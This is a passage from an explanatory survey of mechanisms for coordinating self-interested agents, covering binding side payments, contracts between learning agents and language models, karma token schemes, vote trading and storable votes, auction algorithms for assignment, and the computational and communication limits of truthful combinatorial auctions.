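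Agent 2 gets nothing beyond compensation, even though it has a veto, because using the veto would bring back the default, which is worth no more to it than the agreement. Agent 2 could still get more by threatening to refuse, if agent 1 believed the threat. Kavner acknowledges this gap with an example where two agents get nothing by default and can choose between payoffs of 1 and 1,000 or payoffs of 2 and 100. The first agent may refuse to take part unless the second accepts 2 and 100.

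The order of commitments also matters. Suppose an alternative is worth 3 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2, while the default is worth nothing to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2. Agent 1 can buy agent 2's vote for 1 unit. But if agent 1 can withdraw the promised payment while agent 2's vote stays fixed, it will. Agent 2 then wants to change its vote, and Kavner shows that no stable agreement exists. In practice, the promises must be binding before anyone votes.

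Kavner's result is efficient and balances the budget. The truthfulness theorems rule out any mechanism that does both and also makes honesty a dominant strategy. Kavner avoids this conflict by requiring instead that no group can gain by departing from the agreement. The algorithm takes every agent's true values as given, and the scheme gives agents no reason to reveal them. Kavner reports no experiment.

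### Contracts between learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies promised payments between reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. The agents can agree to binding transfers of reward under specified conditions. The paper proves that *every* subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal if the agents can observe the whole game and have a rich enough set of contracts. This is much stronger than Jackson and Wilkie's result for promises that players make without each other's consent.

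The owners of learning programs can also make contracts with each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) calls a game stable if no owner gains by having its program start paying the others. The shared-good game isn't stable, because an owner can pay the other program just over 1 for each contribution and keep almost 3 a round once that program has learned to contribute.

Language models seem to need such arrangements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six of them in four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. All six models always defected when they played a game once without any mechanism. They cooperated most when they could agree on payments that depended on their actions, or delegate their choice to a mediator with a published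 plan. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, requiring a lone defector to pay the other player 1.5 would be enough. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 for cooperating.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a richer game in which the models had to write the contracts themselves. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour and two green ones for the goal and the start. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. The highest possible joint score is 140.

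On 40 of the 80 boards, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips. Suppose Blue needs only one and both can take a shortest path. If Red keeps the chip, Red scores 70 and Blue scores 0. If Red gives it to Blue, Red's score drops to 65 and Blue's rises to 75, so Red has no reason to give it away for free.

In one version, the players could promise each other up to 20 points on reaching the goal. They had eight turns to negotiate. Another language model then wrote the terms in a form that a program could enforce, and both players had to accept this text. If Blue promised Red 10 points in the case above, Red would score 75 and Blue 65, and both would gain.

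Wyse and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5, each play against a copy of itself. The models did poorly on the unequal boards, and the researchers found that contracts can improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieves. Because each model played only against itself, the experiment doesn't show how well a contract would protect a weak negotiator from a strong one. The scoring rule also determines what every chip is worth, so the players have much less to learn about each other than two airlines would.

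### Finding the right amount

Agent 1 also has to promise the right amount. If it doesn't know agent 2's costs, it has to guess, as with a fixed payment, and if it asked, agent 2 would have reason to overstate its price.

An auction lets agents search for the amount to promise. In Geffner and colleagues' protocol, small promises add up over many rounds, as they do in TACo, but the players use known payoffs to decide in advance how many rounds they need. In TACo, agent 1 learns from agent 2's selections when it has promised enough, so it doesn't need to know agent 2's costs beforehand, although agent 2 can still bluff.

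However, good prices don't guarantee a good outcome. *Decentralized Dynamics in Trading Networks* (Finster, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies buyers and sellers who negotiate in pairs. At each step, one agent accepts the offers that suit it best and makes slightly less generous offers on its other trades. If prices exist at which everyone's preferred trades fit together, the offers usually come close to them. But the agents can keep cycling near those prices without completing all the worthwhile trades, and the loss can persist even with very small steps. TACo's agents make a single shared choice, so once they all select the same option, a smaller trading unit does limit the group's loss.

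## Trading tokens or votes instead of money

Groups often can't or won't settle a disagreement with money. The law usually forbids people to sell their votes. Two driverless cars meeting at a junction may have no accounts to pay from. In *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma*, Elokda, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect that employees may completely reject an auction for charging points at their office. Prices also favour people with more money. When a ride-hailing company raises its fares at busy times, rides go to people who can afford them, and these may not be the people who need them most.

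People could instead pay in tokens that they can earn only by giving way to others. If people could resell the tokens for money, the problem would return, because richer people could buy more of them.

### What gives a token its value

A token with no outside use is worthless in a single decision. If the two agents in the running example traded such tokens, both asset valuations would be zero, so promises in TACo would not change either agent's costs. Agent 1 would keep selecting option 2, agent 2 would keep selecting option 1, and the auction would never end.

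A token gains value when spending it means giving up something else the holder wants. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) analyzes a mechanism in which buyers divide a fixed budget of credits among several items at once and cannot save or transfer the credits. The value of a credit spent on one item is how much it could have improved the buyer's chances of getting another. More often, the alternative is to save the token for a later decision, so its value depends on how long the decisions continue and on who issues new tokens.

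*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) uses a token budget that has to last for a set number of rounds. Spent tokens leave the system, and each good uses up at least one, so a group with 60 tokens for 100 rounds can get at most 60 goods. Tokens left after the last round are worthless, and an agent that runs out early has to sit out the remaining rounds.

If the decisions have no end date, the tokens have to circulate, because creating new ones to compensate agents who give way would dilute everyone else's. An agent with 100 of 1,000 tokens holds 10% of the total, but if the organizer creates another 250 for other agents, the first agent's share falls to 8% even though it has not traded.

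Bidding with tokens also can't show that one agent always cares more than another. Suppose the two agents in the running example face the same choice with the same costs every day. If all of agent 1's costs were ten times higher, its best bids would not change, because winning today and every later win its tokens could buy would all be worth ten times as much to it. The agents therefore bid as if they had equal stakes, and with equal numbers of tokens they would probably each win about half the time. With money, agent 1 could pay for the efficient option every day.

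Tokens help when an agent's stakes vary over time, because the agent can give way on days that matter less to it. Elokda and colleagues cite an earlier result that token schemes of this kind maximize Nash welfare under certain conditions. Nash welfare is the product of the agents' benefits rather than their sum, so scaling up one agent's benefits doesn't change which outcome is best.

### Karma

Karma schemes, which take their name from the idea in Indian religions that a person's deeds affect their future, keep a fixed number of tokens in circulation. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, model a large population in which random pairs meet and compete for something only one of them can have, such as going first at a junction. Each agent submits a sealed bid no larger than its balance. The higher bidder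 wins and pays its bid, and a coin toss settles ties. The payment goes either to the agent that gave way or into a pool that everyone shares. An agent's balance $k$ then changes by

$$k_{t+1} = k_t - p_t + g_t,$$

where $p_t$ is what it paid and $g_t$ is what it received. All payments return to the agents, so the average balance stays constant, as *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) points out.

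Suppose two cars have 9 tokens each. One is in a hurry and bids 6, while the other bids 2. The first car goes ahead and gives the second 6 tokens, which leaves them with 3 and 15. If they meet again, the second car can go first by bidding 4. The balances record past concessions, so nobody has to remember who gave way to whom. This also works between strangers, since a car can use tokens it received from one driver when it meets another.

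An agent has to weigh its present urgency against its possible future need for tokens. Elokda and colleagues model the outcome as a stationary Nash equilibrium, in which every agent follows a rule that turns its urgency and balance into a bid, no agent can do better with a different rule, and the share of agents with each balance stays the same from round to round. They prove that such an equilibrium exists for a broad class of karma schemes. It is still an open question whether there is only one and whether agents would learn to play it.

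In Elokda and colleagues' main example, winning is usually worth 1 to an agent but occasionally 10, and agents often know one round ahead that an urgent occasion is coming. In equilibrium, agents bid more when their need is urgent, and agents with few tokens bid nothing just before an urgent occasion. The researchers simulated 200 agents who each competed 1,000 times. When agents valued the next round nearly as much as the present one, the outcome was almost as efficient as if a dictator who knew everyone's urgency had chosen every winner, and agents shared access far more evenly than under the dictator.

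Agents who ignored the future bid all their tokens every time. When winners paid losers directly, one agent ended up with all the tokens, and coin tosses decided among the rest. Sharing the payments among everyone preserved some turn-taking.

People do much worse than these simulated agents. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) had 400 online participants play in groups of 20 for 50 rounds, starting with 9 tokens each. For half of the groups, winning a round was worth 1 or 5 points with equal probability. For the other half, it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. Compared with random allocation, 19 of the 20 groups gained, with results ranging from a 0.87% loss to a 17.26% gain. The average gain was 5.2% in the first half and 9.5% in the second. Always choosing the more urgent person would have gained 33% and 50%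 respectively, so the groups achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement.

The gains were widely shared. Elokda and colleagues ranked participants by their results and found that every tenth except the lowest did better than the corresponding tenth would have done under random allocation. The lowest tenth were mostly people who had stopped playing. The most common mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake. Training probably helps, because 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 36.7% in one version of the game, compared with 12.9% for the online participants.

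Elokda and colleagues also simulated a simpler rule that gives each player a fixed number of claims to urgency. Even with the wrong number of claims, it achieved about half of the possible gain, which is more than people achieved with karma. But the simulated players made no mistakes, and this rule, like any fixed budget, needs an end date.

US food banks already use a similar system. They bid "shares" for donated food, and the shares they spend go back to the food banks at the end of each day. According to Elokda and colleagues, participation rose and donations moved more freely.

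The 2026 charging study calculated its results, without running a trial, for a charging station that can serve a third or a quarter of its users at a time. Karma caused more delay past drivers' deadlines than serving the earliest deadline first, but it had the highest average payoff because drivers with urgent trips waited much less. The calculation favored the deadline rule by assuming that drivers would report their deadlines honestly.

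### Credits for landing slots

*Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which airlines that hold landing slots can use credits when an airport loses capacity. If capacity falls from 52 landings an hour to 39, an airline with 10 slots is entitled to 7.5. It can take 8 and pay half the price of a slot in credits, or take 7 and receive the same amount. It keeps any unspent credits for later.

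The number of credits an airline will give up depends on the benefit it expects from using them later. If each extra credit adds the same amount to that benefit, this amount corresponds to the asset valuation $b$ in TACo. The credits then behave like money, and Kim and colleagues show that Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result applies to them too. No mechanism can always be efficient, truthful and safe to join without creating credits that dilute the holdings of airlines that don't trade.

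Kim and colleagues simulated their scheme with San Francisco's schedule of 591 arrivals for 20 August 2026. The total cost of delays and cancellations was 41% to 64% lower than under a standard ground-delay procedure when capacity fell mildly, and 7% to 18% lower when it fell severely. The results depended on how the organizer first issued the credits. Giving every airline the same number saved the least in the mild case and the most in the severe one, where it also led to 51 cancelled flights instead of 30. The simulation counted only passengers' refunds as the cost of a cancellation, so it probably overstates the saving in the severe case.

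### Buying votes

When one car gives way to another, the result mostly affects those two, but a vote affects the whole group, so a trade between two voters can harm people who took no part in it.

*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) uses an example with three voters to illustrate both the appeal of vote trading and its problems. Maud and Mary want option M, which is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary. Eve wants option E, which is worth 30 to her. M wins a majority vote, although E is worth more in total. If Eve paid Maud and Mary 13 each for their votes, all three would gain. But Eve needs only one more vote, so she can pay Maud 11 and leave Mary with nothing.

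E is still the better option in total. If E were worth only 15 to Eve, she would still gain by paying Maud 11, but the group would lose 7. She would not make the trade if she had to compensate both of the others, because that would cost her at least 22.

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose agent 1 faces six agents who all have agent 2's costs and asset valuation. Option 2 would save 7.5 asset units for agent 1 but cost the others 10 in total, so option 1 is efficient. Option 1 would also win a vote by six to one. But agent 1 can buy three votes for 1.67 units each, and option 2 then wins by four to three. Agent 1 gains 2.5 units, the sellers break even, and the three unpaid agents lose 5 units in total. In TACo, every promise goes to all six other agents, so with a small trading unit, agent 1 would give way before it had promised enough to change the result.

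A price that matches supply to demand is also hard to find in a vote market. Once someone holds a majority, the remaining votes are worthless, and their owners would sell them for anything. At a price of zero, though, Eve would always want another vote. Casella and colleagues get around this by requiring supply to match demand only on average. When the two differ, a random draw decides who trades. The researchers assume voters do not know which side the others are on and consider both sides equally likely.

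In the equilibrium they find, everyone except the two voters with the most at stake offers to sell. Those two try to buy a majority, though either may sometimes offer to sell instead. In the three-voter example, Maud sells, Eve buys, and Mary does each half the time, so she must be indifferent between them. If Mary tries to buy at price $p$, she has an even chance of getting Maud's vote ahead of Eve. If she sells, Eve decides, and there is an even chance that Eve buys Mary's vote instead of Maud's. Eve's choice suits Mary half the time, which is worth 6 to her on average. The price must therefore satisfy

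$$\tfrac{1}{2}(12-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6 = 6 + \tfrac{1}{2}p,$$

so $p$ is 3. Eve ends up deciding three times out of four and Mary the rest of the time. The expected total value is 38.75, slightly below the 39 that majority rule gives when each voter is equally likely to be on either side. The market does better only if Eve's stake is above 32.

Whenever votes change hands in this equilibrium, one person ends up with a majority of the votes. This is a bigger disadvantage in larger groups. With 101 voters, majority rule gives each person a 54% chance of getting their preferred option, because their own vote is sometimes decisive. In the market, the buyer always gets their preferred option and everyone else gets theirs half the time, an average of 50.5%. The market does better only if the buyer's stakes are very high. With 501 voters, the highest stake has to be about 20 times the average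 of all stakes except the top two.

Casella and colleagues tested the theory with groups of five or nine Caltech students, who could trade for two minutes before each vote. Prices started above the predicted level and fell with experience. In one nine-person market, the predicted price was between 50 and 100, depending on attitudes to risk, and the estimated long-run price was 143. One person gained control less often than predicted, though still 80% of the time in small groups with experience. Efficiency followed the theory very closely. For that nine-person market, the theory implies an expected total of 1,958 points with trading, compared with 2,078 under majority rule. In a market where most stakes were low and a few were high, the totals were nearly equal, at 1,501 with trading and 1,496 under majority rule.

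This concentration of power occurs even when voters know which side has the majority. Casella and Turban, in *Democracy undone. Systematic minority advantage in competitive vote markets*, find that only the voter with the strongest preference on each side then buys votes, so the minority can win if its buyer outbuys the majority's.

### Storing votes

*Storable Votes* (Casella, 2002) proposes letting people shift their own votes between decisions instead of selling them. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara vote on three proposals. Each strongly opposes one proposal and mildly supports the other two.

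| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Against, 9 | For, 2 | For, 2 |
| Ben | For, 2 | Against, 9 | For, 2 |
| Cara | For, 2 | For, 2 | Against, 9 |

With one vote each per proposal, all three proposals pass by two to one, and each person gets a value of 4. If they can store votes and each casts all three against the proposal they oppose, all three proposals fail and each person gets 9. This is a Nash equilibrium. Ann can free up votes by casting only one or two against proposal 1, but she still can't outvote Ben's or Cara's three votes.

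Equilibrium strategies are much harder to work out when people don't know each other's preferences. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that laboratory participants did not play the equilibrium strategies. They did cast more votes when they cared more about a decision, and efficiency was still very close to the theoretical prediction.

Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, resampled voters' responses about real elections to estimate the effect of giving each voter a bonus vote to add to one contest. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest, and total welfare rose in 85% to 95% of the cases where it won. These figures are estimates, not results from an election that used the bonus vote.

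Storable votes give everyone a say in every decision, and nobody can buy anyone else's influence. But voters still have no reason to consider the harm they cause others by winning. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each value blocking their proposal at 3 instead of 9. Casting all three votes against it is still an equilibrium, but now each person gets 3, less than the 4 they would get from ordinary voting. In Casella's analysis, gains are accordingly assured only under certain conditions, such as enough voters, preferences that are not too polarized, or a long enough series of decisions.

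Elokda and colleagues mention a version by Macías in which the winning side gives up the votes it used and the group redistributes them, but Macías studied it only for two voters. If Ann had to compensate Ben and Cara in full for blocking proposal 1, she would have to give them 4. She would do so if blocking it were worth 9 to her, but not if it were worth 3.

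## The cost of computing and communicating a good outcome

TACo's agents choose from a list of options that someone has to draw up. Four aircraft can arrive in 24 orders, but ten can arrive in 3,628,800. If a coordinator needed a thousandth of a second to work out the speed changes for each order, ten aircraft would take an hour and twelve would take five and a half days.

TACo's messages stay short even when the list of orders is long. Naming one of 24 orders takes five bits, so the 53 steps of the median simulated auction come to about 265 bits. If the four aircraft had instead reported all their costs as 16-bit numbers, they would have sent 1,536 bits. Ten aircraft have 3.6 million possible orders, and naming one still takes only 22 bits. But each aircraft has to know its own cost for every order before it can pick the best one, and the offer and pay tables would have 36 million entries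 each.

Dividing up items creates even longer lists. There are over a million ways to divide ten items among four agents, and over a trillion ways to divide twenty.

A long list is less of a problem if the outcomes have a simple structure. Suppose the landing times are fixed slots and each aircraft's preferences depend only on its own slot. Ten aircraft can then describe their preferences over all 3.6 million orders with ten numbers each. This structure doesn't quite fit the waypoint problem, where an aircraft's delay depends on which other aircraft arrive just before and after it.

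### An auction for slots or tasks

The assignment problem is to match $n$ agents with $n$ slots or tasks so that the total value is as high as possible. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) describes a 1979 method that solves it with a program that simulates an auction. Each slot $j$ has a price $p_j$, and an agent $i$ that values the slot at $a_{ij}$ would make a profit of $a_{ij} - p_j$ from it.

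An agent without a slot takes the one that offers it the highest profit, even if another agent already holds it. It raises the price of that slot by

$$(\text{best profit} - \text{second-best profit}) + \varepsilon .$$

Without the $\varepsilon$, this is the largest increase that still leaves the agent as happy with the slot as with its second choice. An agent that loses its slot bids again, and the auction ends when every agent has a slot.

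Suppose three aircraft value three slots as follows.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Aircraft B | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Aircraft C | 8 | 7 | 2 |

With all prices starting at zero and $\varepsilon = 1$, the auction takes five bids.

| Bid | Bidder | Its profit from slots 1, 2 and 3 | Slot taken | New price | Aircraft displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10, 8, 1 | 1 | 3 | None |
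| 2 | B | 6, 5, 3 | 1 | 5 | A |
| 3 | C | 3, 7, 2 | 2 | 5 | None |
| 4 | A | 5, 3, 1 | 1 | 8 | B |
| 5 | B | 1, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | None |

The total value is 20, the highest of the six possible assignments.

In general, the result is within $n\varepsilon$ of the best total. When the auction ends, every agent's profit is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest it could get at the final prices, so any other assignment can raise the agents' total profit at those prices by at most $\varepsilon$ per agent. Both assignments use every slot once, so the prices cancel when their total profits are compared. The promised payments cancel in the same way in the bound on TACo's loss.

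If all the values are whole numbers, an $\varepsilon$ below $1/n$ guarantees the best assignment, because any worse assignment would fall short by at least 1. In the example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 is small enough, but the auction takes nine bids. With an $\varepsilon$ of 5, it takes only three, one for each aircraft, because the prices jump so high that nobody challenges an earlier bid. The total is then 17.

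Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero can make the auction run forever. Bertsekas gives an example with three agents who all value two of the slots equally and see no value in the third. They keep taking the two good slots from each other without raising the prices. A small positive $\varepsilon$ turns this into a price war that lasts about $C/\varepsilon$ bids, where $C$ is the value of a good slot. If $C$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the three agents need over 3,000 bids.

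*Optimal transport* (2020) gives a general limit of $n(C/\varepsilon + 1)$ bids for an auction whose prices start at zero, where $C$ is now the largest value in the problem. For ten aircraft with whole-number values up to 100 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.09, the auction finds the best of 3.6 million orders in at most about 11,000 bids.

### Reducing the increment

To shorten price wars, the program can run the auction with a large $\varepsilon$ first, keep the final prices, and run it again with a smaller $\varepsilon$. In the example, the first run, with an $\varepsilon$ of 5, ends with prices of 7, 7 and 6. A second run from these prices, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, reaches the best assignment in five more bids, for a total of eight instead of nine.

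The saving is much larger when values vary widely. If the highest value rises from 100 to 10,000, the limit for a single run rises about a hundredfold, while the limit for the gradual method roughly doubles. Bertsekas also proposes a cooperative version, in which agents stuck in a price war raise all the contested prices together in one jump.

TACo's trading unit involves a similar tradeoff, since a large unit is faster but a small one is more precise. Bertsekas's auction can cycle if the increment is zero, whereas TACo's agents can cycle if the trading unit is too large.

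Bertsekas's program keeps reducing $\varepsilon$ until it reaches a preset level, so the user knows how accurate the result will be. TACo's agents instead stop as soon as they all select the same option, even if the trading unit is still large.

TACo could adopt the stricter rule. After reaching agreement, agents would keep reducing the trading unit and selecting again until the limit on the group's loss was small enough. In the earlier example, where agent 1 had 0.2 asset units at stake and agent 2 had 0.9, agent 1 could get the worse option chosen by going first when the trading unit was 1. Continuing with a unit of 0.5 would have moved both agents to the better option.

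This rule would not always correct the payments. In the running example, agent 1 would still pay one unit, because both agents already select option 2 and neither has a reason to undo the earlier promises. Overshooting is harmless in Bertsekas's auction because nobody pays. The two-stage run above ends with slot 1 priced at 12.9, more than it is worth to any aircraft. Bertsekas notes that in a real auction, an agent left with a worthless object might need compensation, but leaves this aside because the aim is fast computation.

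### Auctions among robots on the same team

A team of robots may have to divide up tasks without a central computer, and some robots may be out of each other's radio range. Choi, Brunet and How proposed consensus-based auctions for this problem in 2009. Each robot scores the tasks by how much it could contribute to the mission, for example by how quickly it could reach each one. It also records the highest bid it knows of for each task and which robot made it.

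The robots alternate between bidding and comparing their lists of bids with their neighbours' lists. When two lists show different bids for a task, the higher bid replaces the lower one, so the highest bids spread through the team. A robot that finds it has lost a task bids for another. If it had planned a sequence of tasks, it also gives up the tasks after the lost one, because it scored them on the assumption that it would do the lost task first.

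Suppose robot 1 scores task X at 10 and task Y at 9, while robot 2 scores them at 9 and 1. Robot 1 wins X and robot 2 has to take Y, for a total of 11. Swapping the tasks would give the best total, 18. Choi and colleagues' method guarantees at least half of the best total if each task adds less to a robot's score the more tasks the robot already has.

The robots in these auctions have to agree on who made the highest bid, whereas TACo's agents have to agree on an outcome that some of them dislike. The robots also pay nothing for the tasks they win, which works because they share a goal and report their scores honestly. A robot that served its own owner could inflate its score for whichever task the owner preferred.

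### Choosing the winners when bids cover several items

In a combinatorial auction, participants bid on bundles of items. Suppose airline P offers 6 for slots 1 and 2, airline Q offers 7 for slots 2 and 3, and airline R offers 6 for slots 3 and 4. Accepting the highest bid first gives Q its slots and blocks the other two airlines. The best choice is to accept the bids from P and R, which total 12.

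The best combination of bids is easy to see when there are only three, but with $k$ bids there are $2^k$ combinations to accept or reject. Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm, in *The Winner Determination Problem*, put the practical limit for checking them all at about 30 bids. Choosing the best combination is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case in reasonable time could also be used to solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve in reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

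The problem is NP-hard even if every bid offers the same amount and no bundle has more than three items. If each bidder can win only one of its bids, it is NP-hard even with at most two items per bundle. But if each bidder wants only one item, the problem becomes the assignment problem, which Bertsekas's auction solves quickly.

Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, add that it is NP-hard to guarantee a total much closer to the best than a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of items. For 100 items, that factor would mean about a tenth of the best total. These results concern the worst case, and Lehmann and colleagues point to methods that work well for the sizes and types of auction found in practice.

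### How much bidders would have to communicate

Even with unlimited computing power, an auctioneer would need to know what the bundles are worth to each bidder. With $m$ items, a bidder can win any of $2^m - 1$ bundles, which is more than a billion for 30 items. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) considered communicating that many values beyond any human or machine. A computer can now send a billion numbers easily, but 60 items would require more than a quintillion, and the bidder would first have to work out what each bundle is worth.

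Nisan and Segal prove that bidding in several rounds does not avoid this in the worst case, even if bidders try to describe only the bundles that matter. Any procedure that finds the best allocation must also reveal bundle prices at which each bidder prefers what it gets. If bidders' preferences can take any form, these prices contain as much information as one bidder's complete list of values.

Suppose two bidders have to divide 30 items. An unexpectedly high value for any one bundle could change which split is best, so the auctioneer can't safely ignore any bundle. The communication needed grows exponentially with the number of items, even if all the bidders are honest and the group only wants to guarantee more than it would get by selling everything as one bundle.

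The result also applies to TACo when it finds a nearly efficient option. If the options are all the ways to divide 30 items between two agents, each selection takes only 30 bits, so the agents must sometimes take a very large number of turns.

Some kinds of preference require much less communication. If the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another, a single price for each item is enough. If the items are identical, finding the best allocation of 1,000 items can require communicating 1,000 numbers, but getting within a fixed percentage of the best total value requires communication that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. With diminishing returns alone, finding the exact optimum can still take exponential communication.

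### Shortcuts that reward lying

VCG's guarantee of honesty depends on finding the exact optimum. If that takes too long, switching to a faster method that finds a reasonably good outcome can remove the guarantee.

Suppose the slot auction uses VCG payments but accepts the highest bid first. If all three airlines bid honestly, Q wins. Without Q, the others would have obtained a total value of 12. With Q they get nothing, so Q pays 12 for slots it values at 7. Q would have done better to bid less than 6 and lose.

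Airline P has a reason to exaggerate. If it claims a value of 8 for slots worth 6 to it, the auction accepts P's bid first and then R's. Without P, the auction would have chosen Q's bid of 7. With P, the others get a value of 6 from R's bid, so P pays the difference of 1 and makes a profit of 5.

P's lie also raises the group's total from 7 to 12. As Nisan and Ronen explain, an agent gains from lying under VCG payments only if the lie leads the method to a better outcome, given what the others report.

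But agents can't always tell which lies will help them. Nisan and Ronen give an example of an auction that mistakenly gives the item to the second-highest bidder and charges the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at \$2 million, Bob at \$1.7 million and Carol at \$1 million. If they all bid honestly, Bob wins and pays \$1 million. Alice therefore wants to bid less than Bob, Bob then wants to bid less than Alice, and Carol may end up with the item.

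Nisan and Ronen propose that each agent report its true values and optionally add an appeal, which is a different set of reports for the method to try. The mechanism compares the resulting outcomes using the original reports and keeps the best one. Airline P could report its true value of 6 and suggest trying 8, which would lead to the allocation worth 12. An agent that knows of a useful lie can therefore test it without misreporting its values, although honesty is still not a dominant strategy in the strict sense.

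### Finding the exact best of fewer outcomes

A stricter fix is to limit the possible outcomes before anyone reports, then find the exact best one among them. VCG then works as usual, because the excluded outcomes have no effect on it.

For example, the auctioneer could decide in advance to sell slots 1 and 2 together and slots 3 and 4 together. Airlines P and R each get one pair, for a total value of 12. Without P, the best allocation would give Q all four slots, for a value of 7, so P pays 1, the difference between 7 and R's value of 6. R also pays 1, and neither airline can gain by lying about its values.

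The pairs suit these airlines but would not suit two airlines that each wanted a single slot. If one valued slot 1 at 5 and another valued slot 2 at 4, only one of them could win, and the group would get 5 instead of 9. Nisan and Ronen prove that any truthful combinatorial auction that uses VCG payments but is not always optimal will sometimes cause this type of waste, by failing to give an item to the only bidder who wants it.

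Larger blocks make the calculation easier but the result worse. With 1,024 items in ten blocks, each bidder considers at most 1,024 combinations of blocks, instead of $2^{1024}$ bundles. In *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, Qiu and Weinberg (2024) improve on this by allowing many different divisions of the items into blocks, which makes it likely that at least one division puts the most important items in separate blocks. With $k$ blocks in each division, the guaranteed share of the best total is proportional to $k/m$, instead of $\sqrt{k}/m$ with a single division. They also prove that no mechanism of this kind can do much better for general preferences.

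Nisan and Ronen prove that the loss can be unlimited in a broad class of cost-minimization problems, such as choosing the cheapest network links for a broadcast. If the mechanism excludes the best set of links, the links it has to use instead can be arbitrarily expensive.

A coordinator faces the same risk when it shortens a list of arrival orders. Suppose it picks 20 of the 3.6 million possible orders for ten aircraft before learning the aircraft's costs. With VCG over those 20 orders, each aircraft does best by reporting its costs honestly, and TACo can find a nearly efficient order among them. But if all 20 put the same aircraft near the end and that aircraft is very short of fuel, neither mechanism can prevent the loss. If the coordinator chooses the list after the aircraft report their costs, they have a reason to lie to influence the list.

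### How much truthful mechanisms give up

The table compares the best known guarantees for combinatorial auctions whose communication grows moderately with the number of items. Each entry is the factor by which the total value can fall short of the best possible, so 1 means the best possible value and 2 means at least half of it. With subadditive preferences, two bundles are never worth more together than separately. XOS preferences are a narrower class that includes all preferences with diminishing returns. A bidder with XOS preferences has several price lists for the items and values a bundle by whichever list gives the highest total. Entries that contain $m$ leave out constant factors.

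| Preferences | Honest bidders | Truthful, without randomness | Truthful, with randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | 2 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $(\log\log m)^3$ |
| XOS | 1.58 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $\log\log m$ |
| Substitutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Randomness makes a large difference. For a million items, $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ is about 224, while $\log\log m$ is about 4.3 (using base-2 logarithms). Rubinstein and Singla's *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* achieved the XOS result in October 2026, improving on a factor of $(\log\log m)^2$ from 2021. For subadditive preferences, *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* (2026) gives $(\log\log m)^3$ as the best known factor.

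Rubinstein and Singla's mechanism sets prices and lets the bidders arrive in random order. It chooses at random whether to sell the items separately or all together. Each bidder takes whichever of the remaining items it likes best at the posted prices. Because its report cannot change those prices, it has no reason to lie. If the designer also has a few samples of each bidder's likely preferences, a similar mechanism guarantees almost half of the best expected total for XOS bidders. When bidders arrive in a fixed order, no mechanism can guarantee more than half, even with honest bidders and a single item.

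For general preferences, the best known factor is about $\sqrt{m}$ with honest bidders and $m/\log m$ for truthful mechanisms without randomness. Researchers don't know whether the second factor has to be so much worse. Qiu (2026) shows in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* that a factor of about $m/\log m$ is the best possible for mechanisms that meet a stricter definition of truthfulness, never leave a bidder worse off, and never pay a bidder.

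The stricter definition matters when an auction has several rounds. In most research on combinatorial auctions, a mechanism counts as truthful if honesty is best whenever the other bidders' actions fit some possible preferences. But suppose Alice can open with one of two messages, and Bob plans to help her after the first and hurt her after the second. Bob's plan might not fit any possible preferences, but if the second message is the honest one, Alice could still do better by sending the first. To be a dominant strategy, honesty must be best even against plans like Bob's.

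Qiu proves that even when items are substitutes, if there are many bidders, no deterministic mechanism with moderate communication can both make honesty the best choice whatever the others do and guarantee any fixed share of the best total value. VCG finds the best allocation with moderate communication in that case, but it is truthful only in the usual, weaker sense. TACo's agents see every selection before responding, so they can also make threats that would leave another agent worse off for being honest.

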